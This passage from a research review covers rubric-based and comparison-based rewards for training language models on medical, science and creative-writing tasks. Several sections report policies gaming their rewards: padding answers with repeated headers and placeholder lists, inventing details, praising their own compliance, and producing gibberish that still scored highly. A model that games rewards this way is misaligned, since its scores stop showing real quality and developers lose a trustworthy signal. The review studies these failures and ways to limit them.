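One method divides training into stages. After each stage, a model reads some of the policy's answers and proposes a clearer wording for one criterion. The new wording takes effect only if it brings the grader's verdicts on other answers closer to those of a reference panel, and a separate review confirms that the requirement still means the same thing. Without the review, the rubric could gradually come to match whatever the policy already does, because the model keeps revising it in light of the policy's answers.

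The weights change as well. The program sorts the criteria into groups by importance and type, and adjusts each group according to how often the policy fails it:

weight = base weight × e^τ, where τ ← τ + η(L − L̄)

Here L is the policy's failure rate for that group, L̄ is the average across groups, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Limits on τ keep an optional criterion from outweighing a required one.

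PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, has known answers, so scoring it required no judge. Compared with ordinary GRPO on unrevised rubrics, MetaRubric raised accuracy from 72.4 to 78.4 percent for one Qwen model, from 70.0 to 76.8 for a larger one, and from 51.6 to 72.0 for a Gemma model. But Dr. GRPO, the variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation, reached 76.6, 76.4 and 70.8 percent without changing the criteria. Changing the training formula alone therefore produced most of the improvement.

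The evidence for revision is slightly stronger on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, where GPT-5.5 scored the accuracy of the answers. MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher than ordinary GRPO. When Fan and Yoon froze the wording and weights of the criteria but kept the rest of the method, the smaller Qwen model scored 3.2 points lower. Each result comes from a single training run.

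Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy on the finished rubric from the start. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the policy trained while the rubric was changing, 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric and 8.8 for no training. If revision helped only by producing a better rubric, the new policy should have scored at least 13.0.

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for writing and roleplay. Every five training steps, a model examined the policy's answers and revised the criteria, how the grader scored them, or how the program combined the scores. A proposed change took effect only if it improved the rewards for a set of recent answers. Three language models judged the resulting policies.

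| Training signal | WritingBench | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Revising the criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final version of the revised reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Revising criteria, scoring and combination | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The differences in writing are small, but the roleplay scores show the same pattern as the medical scores. A criterion may be useful only at a certain point in training. For example, a criterion about whether a ghost story's ending explains its clues does little for a policy that can't yet include everything the request asks for. These results suggest that holding criteria fixed is part of the problem, and that no single improved list would solve it.

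Revising the rubric also seems to have limited gaming on writing tasks. Li and colleagues checked answers for known gaming patterns that they had hidden from the model revising the rubric. The patterns appeared in 7.7 percent of the starting model's answers, in about 14 percent after training on either of two kinds of fixed rubric, and in 6.5 percent after training with revisions.

### Leaving out criteria at random

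All of these methods need a model that can write better criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the wording alone and changes only which criteria count. At each training step, it ignores a new random part of the rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

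The researchers first measured how badly an ordinary training run goes wrong. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen's answers to HealthBench-Hard. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72 percent. A second run, on science prompts, went worse. On a test of research questions, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

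By then, the answers consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every answer from late in training reached the length limit. Some of the criteria encouraged this. A medical rubric about nursemaid's elbow, an arm injury in small children, has one criterion for including a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and another for using each of two names for the injury at least twice.

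Dropping about half of the criteria at each step reduced the damage:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's highest score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Claude's average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited, steps 400–600 | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
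| Training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

The policy's word choices also stayed less predictable. In science, its average entropy between steps 300 and 600 was 0.347 with dropout and 0.295 without. Medicine showed a smaller difference in the same direction. At step 600, the medical answers improved most on criteria about adapting to the patient's situation, where the share that Claude accepted rose from 31 to 44 percent.

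Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have produced a policy that scored 67.5 percent, well above the late average with dropout. But finding that point takes a stronger judge or some other signal, such as the gap Mahmoud proposed, so dropout is useful mainly to developers who have neither.

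The effect is probably real, at least in science. Yang and colleagues tested three model sizes in each field, and dropping half the criteria raised the late score in five of the six comparisons and left it level in the sixth. The medical gains are less certain. When the researchers ran one medical configuration twice with a 4-billion-parameter model, the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1 percent, compared with 23.2 percent without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than the 1.9-point gain in the main medical experiment.

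It isn't clear why dropout helps. Yang and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise, which they present as an intuition. Suppose one eulogy is 0.8 points ahead of the group's average because of a single criterion, and another is 0.2 points ahead on each of four. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, both eulogies keep the same share of their lead on average, but the lead varies from step to step:

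variance of the lead = f(1 − f) · Σ dⱼ²

Here dⱼ is the lead on criterion j. When f is one half, the variance is 0.16 for the first eulogy and 0.04 for the second. The first loses its entire lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16. Training should therefore progress more steadily toward answers that are better in several ways than toward a trick that satisfies one criterion.

A template that satisfies ten criteria at once is a broad improvement by this measure, so dropout would barely affect it. Near-duplicate criteria cause the same problem. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with probability one half leaves at least one in place seven times out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together. The late scores were higher in all six comparisons they report, but in the medical configuration they ran twice, the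 earlier pair of runs favored ordinary dropout.

Dropping too many criteria seems to be harmful. At a dropout rate of 60 percent, the late medical score was 27.7, compared with 28.2 without dropout. The researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. The noise can't be responsible, because f(1 − f) is almost the same at 60 percent as at 50. But this was a single run, the difference was only half a point, and the results at lower rates were also uneven (29.2 at 30 percent, 28.5 at 40).

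A more serious limit is that Claude also graded with rubrics. These differed from the training rubrics, and physicians wrote the medical ones, but Claude's score still measures how many listed criteria an answer meets. Judges without a rubric might still prefer the untrained model, as they did in Mahmoud's medical experiment. Dropout makes the policy less able to rely on any one criterion, but it can't add a penalty for padding that the rubric lacks.

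### Whose judgment a revision follows

A revised rubric is still a proxy, and the policy optimizes it until the next revision. Frequent revision gives the policy less time to exploit each version. Revision can also add a missing criterion, but only if the reviser notices that it is missing.

In all of these methods, a language model identifies what to change in the criteria. People's criteria drift because of their own reactions to what they read, whereas GPT-5.4's revisions reflect its own preferences about scripts. A policy that trains on thousands of these revisions will learn to write scripts that match those preferences. This objection also applies to fixed rubrics, since models write most of those as well, but each revision adds more of the model's preferences in the areas where the policy is still changing.

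The objection is weakest for factual tasks, where an answer key can show whether a revision helped. In *AMARIS*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 revise rubrics using a record of its earlier edits and their effects, which made it less likely to keep reversing its own changes. The policy they trained answered 41.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, compared with 38.8 percent for the best competing method. GPT-5.1's preferences can't explain that gain, but they might explain some of the gain on WritingBench, from 56.9 to 60.4, because a language model grades that test.

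Li and colleagues used judges from several companies, which guards against the preferences of one model but not against preferences that the models share. For evaluative tasks, the most useful check therefore comes from the students who compared Tian and colleagues' scripts, and they mostly agreed with the revisions.

People could also make some of the revisions. Tian and colleagues' flaw-based method made 3,336 rubric revisions across its three types of video. If a person needed half an hour each time to read eight scripts and write the new criteria, the work would take about 1,700 hours. At Mercor's average rate of pay, it would cost about $175,000, less than what Lambert considers a small contract for preference data. Speed would be a greater problem, because RARE can't update the policy until the new criteria are written. A developer could avoid the wait by having screenwriters revise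 the rubrics between training runs, but the screenwriters would then be working from an earlier policy's scripts.

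## Rewards that keep an overall judgment

The program usually still adds up the verdicts, however often a developer revises the rubric. A developer can instead have a judge assess the text as a whole, and use written criteria only to inform the judge or to rule out answers. This avoids adding up qualities that depend on one another, but it brings back some of the problems that led developers to use rubrics.

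### Comparing two texts

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write in Chinese by having a judge compare pairs of its texts. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a request and two answers. It writes a few principles suited to that request, criticizes both answers and scores each from 0 to 10, but only the order of the two scores affects the reward.

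There is no reference answer, so the program picks one of the policy's answers at random, and the judge compares the others with it. A winner gets an advantage of +1 and a loser gets −1, whatever the margin. If the answer picked is so strong or weak that nearly every comparison goes the same way, the program discards the prompt. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons per prompt, while a five-criterion rubric takes 80 verdicts. Each comparison takes more computation than a verdict, though, because the judge has to write out its principles and criticisms.

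On two sets of writing preferences, the judge picked the preferred text only 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A conventional reward model, trained on far more comparisons, was right 64.7 and 62.8 percent of the time. But training with the judge produced a better writer. On 211 requests, a separate reward model built from human annotations gave the starting model 1.23, the policy trained with the conventional reward model 2.83, and the policy trained on the judge's comparisons 3.84. As with GPT-4o-mini in medicine, a grader's accuracy on ordinary texts poorly predicted how well it would work in training.

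The two policies also used different training formulas, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference. In a second experiment, which started from a model that could already write well, human evaluators compared texts for 166 requests. They preferred the policy trained on comparisons in 47 cases and the starting model in 13. When the alternative was a policy trained with the reward model, they preferred the comparison-trained policy in 28 cases and the alternative in 18, with 120 ties. That gap could easily be due to chance.

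### Rubrics written to support a verdict

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use rubrics without adding up scores for each criterion. One small model writes a rubric for the prompt. Another reads the rubric and two answers, comments on each criterion, and picks the better answer. The researchers train the two models in alternation, rewarding each when the final pick matches a recorded preference.

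One of their prompts is the question of whether a thumb war is violent. Under the rubric's two hard rules, an answer must deal with thumb wars and consider both physical and psychological violence. The rubric also has four looser principles, such as balance and a respectful tone. An answer about armed conflict loses because it breaks the first rule, however balanced it is.

This resembles the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues tested, except that the judge learns from preferences how to use the criteria. Across a range of tests, the trained pair identified the better answer 74.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 58.9 percent for an untrained model of the same size that wrote a rubric and then judged with it. On a benchmark of writing preferences, which neither model in the pair had trained on, the pair was right only 63.2 percent of the time.

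The results for trained policies are more encouraging. Training with Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists had produced lower scores than training with the Skywork reward model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the two benchmarks where a judge compares whole answers. Starting from the same Qwen model, Xu and colleagues scored 57.8 on Arena-Hard and 47.1 on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.1 and 44.8 for Skywork. Criteria can apparently help a policy win overall comparisons if the reward isn't their sum. But Xu and colleagues took the Skywork scores from earlier work, so the training data may have differed, and correcting for length cuts the AlpacaEval lead to one point. On a creative writing benchmark, their best policy scored 39.3, about the same as the 38.8 for one trained with *Rubrics as Rewards*.

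### Do weighted rubrics assume independent qualities?

Some researchers think that writing criteria down at all is a mistake in creative work. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, argue that a weighted rubric assumes its dimensions are statistically independent. In their notation, it replaces the probability of a creative choice x given all the requirements at once with a product:

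P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ Π P(x | yᵢ)

They object that psychology, plot and tone are tightly connected in fiction, so this can't be right.

But a weighted sum needs only preferential independence, which means that the value of one feature doesn't depend on another. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence, which concerns how often features occur together. Suppose 45 of 100 eulogies have both an anecdote and sensory detail, 45 have neither, and 10 have only one. The two features are strongly correlated, but if listeners value each by the same amount whether or not the other is present, a sum still ranks every speech correctly. The features are also dependent among speeches of equal quality. If each feature is worth one point, every speech worth one point has exactly one of them.

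A weighted sum can still rank speeches wrongly when the features are statistically independent. Suppose the funny story and the hospital account each appear in half of the speeches, and all four combinations are equally common. The features are independent, but they still spoil each other, so no weights give the right ranking. The product formula would describe a rubric only if each weighted score were the logarithm of a probability, which rubrics don't require.

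Zou and Xu are right that a plain sum leaves out interactions, but the problem is narrower than they claim, and their own experience fits the narrower version. They first had annotators score fiction on six dimensions divided into many smaller ones, and found that a judgment such as "this paragraph does not work as a whole" couldn't be assigned to any dimension.

They therefore recorded conversations in which one person questioned an expert about particular choices in a story until the expert's reasoning was explicit. An hour of conversation yields 10 to 20 usable samples, so their roughly 100 samples came from perhaps five to ten hours. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate this reasoning, which took under six minutes on one processor.

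To test it, the researchers measured how strongly the model favored the better of two continuations in 20 literary cases. The measure rose from 14.4 to 23.9, and it didn't rise in 20 factual cases. The literary result is weak evidence because they chose that version of the model from seven partly because it had the lowest p-value, 0.041.

Zou and Xu did not have anyone judge the trained model's writing, and they did not compare it with a rubric-trained model. They argue that reading and writing don't need separate tests, because a language model uses the same probabilities to recognize good prose and to produce it. But after training, the model assigned lower probabilities to passages from published literature, which is evidence against this argument. The average log probability per token fell from −2.89 to −3.70. Zou and Xu attribute the fall to a general narrowing of the model's output,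 which may be right, but the fall still shows that a model can get better at choosing between two options without becoming more likely to write like published authors.

### Learning from the works themselves

A developer can also skip the verdicts and reasons and train a model on good writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Three AI models and writers trained in leading American graduate programs wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors. 28 expert readers and 516 general readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

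| Comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt | Experts, quality | Experts, style | General readers, quality | General readers, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI given instructions and examples | 27% | 29% | 57% | 51% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author's works | 58% | 74% | 70% | 80% |

The first row converts the study's odds ratios, which make the gaps look larger, to percentages. For example, the 27 percent corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.13.

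Experts clearly disfavored the AI's excerpts before fine-tuning, but afterward they preferred them modestly on quality and strongly on style. Fine-tuning also removed many habits that made the excerpts recognizable as AI writing. An automatic detector flagged 97 percent of the excerpts written from instructions but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Measurable habits, especially clichés, explained about a sixth of the link between detectability and experts' dislike before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterward. The median cost was $81 per author.

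This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can learn literary qualities without anyone listing them, because it rests on blind judgments by skilled readers. No model in the study trained on a rubric, so the study doesn't show how the method compares with rubrics. The models date from 2024, so the first row may no longer describe what instructions alone can achieve. The task also suits the method, because a named author's books define the target style. No comparable collection exists for a task like writing a eulogy for a bus driver who hated fuss. A developer could collect admired eulogies by many people, but the study doesn't show that a mixed collection would work as well as one author's books. The legal position is also unsettled, with dozens of lawsuits over training on copyrighted books.

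Some of what people value may not be in the text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with expert writers who learned that they had preferred AI excerpts. Many responded that the worth of writing lies in its process and intention rather than its style. They may have been saving face, but the view is reasonable for a eulogy. A family may care that the speaker knew the man, and no reward computed from the words can measure that.

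### What a verdict on the whole conceals

If the plain eulogy loses a comparison, the developer can't tell whether the judge preferred the other one because it offered the family more comfort or because it was longer. A written explanation helps only if it gives the judge's real reasons. Xu and colleagues reward their rubric writer when the final verdict matches the recorded preference, so a criterion can help earn the reward even if it was nobody's reason for the preference. If people tended to pick longer texts, "covers the subject fully" would predict their choices well. The rubric would then resemble the forms that Sadler's markers filled in to justify a grade they had already chosen.

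Overall verdicts also depend heavily on who gives them. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, experts mostly rejected AI excerpts generated from instructions alone, while general readers slightly preferred them. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have reinforced writing that the experts disliked. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts scored 0.41. Rubrics make graders more consistent, as *Prosa* found, but they don't settle whose taste should count.

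Even the order of the texts can influence a verdict. When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, to prepare training data for their judge, it scored the first text higher about 60 percent of the time. Their own judge initially favored the second text, but further training nearly removed that bias. A developer can also run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation.

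An overall score can also reward the superficial features that Lambert lists, including length and flattery. In *Writing-Zero*, training with the conventional reward model led the policy to explain at length how well its text met the request. These explanations took up 22 percent of the average response, compared with 4 percent for the policy trained on comparisons. When this starts happening, a person or model that sees only the total score has no item score that identifies the problem.

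### Over-optimizing an overall judgment

Optimizing too hard against a reward model goes wrong, just as it does with a rubric. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2023 in an experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judges. They called its scores the gold reward, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, writing that the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then stalled or fell.

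Aouad and colleagues worked out how much more preference data helps. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed roughly:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

Here K is how far the policy may drift from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. Once K passes log(pM), allowing more drift can't raise the ceiling on the policy's gain and risks over-optimization. More comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. It is about 3.7σ when pM is 1,000 and about 5.3σ when pM is a million, so multiplying the number of comparisons by a thousand raises it by 41 percent.

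The formula fitted their experiments closely. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, current Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters as the imperfect copies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The limit applies however a developer turns the comparisons into a reward, so it would also apply if a model wrote rubrics from them. But the calculation assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality, while a real judge starts with a lot of information about good writing.

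*Writing-Zero* contains a cruder example from 2025. During training with the conventional reward model, some of the policy's answers turned into gibberish. The same policy scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the paper, while the policy trained on comparisons scored 8.29. WritingBench grades by rubric, so gibberish had apparently received high scores from both a learned overall reward and a set of criteria. However, the reward model that Jia and colleagues kept for testing gave the policy a low score.

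Changing the training method doesn't remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines under direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model, and when a developer generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

In the medical experiments, the judges without a rubric who preferred the untrained model caught the padding partly because no policy had been trained against them. If their verdicts had been the reward, training would have favored whatever flaws they overlooked.

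### Criteria as minimum conditions

A rubric is better for detecting missing requirements, while an overall judgment is better for assessing whether the parts work together. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, combines the two for creative writing. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the writing, and a second model checks stated constraints such as length and format. An answer must meet all the constraints to pass and gets no partial credit.

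In their example, the task is an advertising slogan that starts with "X" and has at most 15 words. One slogan obeys and scores 8.9 for quality, while another breaks the rules and scores 9.0. The reward model alone would favor the second. The program therefore subtracts a penalty δ from every answer that breaks a constraint, large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

δ ≥ (n · r_max + n · γ − Σ rᵢ) / (n − k)

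Here n is the number of answers, k the number that break a constraint, r_max the highest score among those k, Σ rᵢ the sum of all the scores, and γ how far below the group's average those k answers must fall. Suppose three answers score 19 in total, and one of them, which scored 8, breaks a constraint. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2, or 4. That answer's score drops to 4, and the group's average falls to 5. If every answer breaks a constraint, the program discards the group.

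| Reward (Qwen2.5-32B) | WritingBench, out of 10 | ComplexBench, following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 74.8% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% |
| Penalty, without filtering of uninformative groups | 7.34 | 77.8% |
| Penalty, with filtering | 7.93 | 79.0% |

Training on each reward alone made the policy worse at what that reward didn't measure. The penalty did better than averaging on both tests, though most of its advantage in writing came from filtering out groups with too little contrast to learn from. One task was to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, opening with a prescribed sentence. The policy trained only on writing quality wrote a warm letter but left out the sentence, while the one trained on an average included the sentence but wrote a formulaic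 letter.

Human evaluators also compared texts for 200 requests. The abstract gives a 72.75 percent win rate, but the results section gives 45.5 percent against the policy trained only on quality and 33.5 percent against the average. Some of the remaining comparisons were ties, so the 33.5 percent figure is compatible with anything from a clear advantage to none.

In *R²-Write*, Liu and colleagues reverse the order of the two parts. Their judge first compares the whole answer with a strong reference, using a rubric as a guide. The policy gets credit for revising its draft sensibly only if the judge rates the finished answer at least as good as the reference. This extra credit raised the WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8 out of 100.

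Minimum conditions would considerably change the ranking of the eulogies for the bus driver. Suppose the group includes a fifth eulogy, the most eloquent, which gets the widow's name wrong. It meets every criterion in the original rubric except the uplifting line, so it scores 0.92, second only to the eulogy that meets them all.

A developer could replace that rubric with four conditions: the speech names his job, tells an anecdote, gets the family's names right and lasts no more than three minutes. Sensory detail, grief and the uplifting line no longer earn anything. A speech that fails any condition gets zero. The others get one point for passing and one for each comparison they win against another speech that passed. Suppose the judge remembers that he hated fuss, but is so taken with the eloquent speech that it overlooks the wrong name. The advantages are then:

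| Eulogy | Weighted sum | Comparisons alone | Conditions, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −1.51 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| With sensory detail | −0.34 | 0 | +0.71 |
| With grief | −0.34 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Every box ticked | +1.34 | −1.41 | −0.71 |
| Eloquent, wrong name | +0.84 | +1.41 | −1.41 |

Comparisons alone no longer penalize the plain eulogy, but they most strongly reinforce the speech with the wrong name. Only the combination ranks the plain eulogy first and the speech with the wrong name last.

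However, this depends on the judge. If the judge preferred ornate speeches, the eulogy that satisfies every checklist item would rank first among the four that pass the conditions. As with a veto, one mistake in checking the conditions can also reduce a good speech's reward to zero.

Comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for 4 speeches but 120 for 16, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. The results also don't show whether the policy is improving, because 4 speeches that pass always share 6 wins, whether they are good or bad. The developer needs an outside test to measure progress. If every speech takes the same approach, one of them still wins, so comparisons don't keep the speeches varied.

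Neither part of the reward can detect whether the story about the purse is true. If the family never mentioned a purse, the policy made the story up, but the speech still meets the condition that it tell an anecdote, and a judge with excellent taste may prefer it because the invention is so good. The developer could add a condition that every event in the speech appear in the family's notes. A grader could check that, but it would work only if the notes included a story worth telling.
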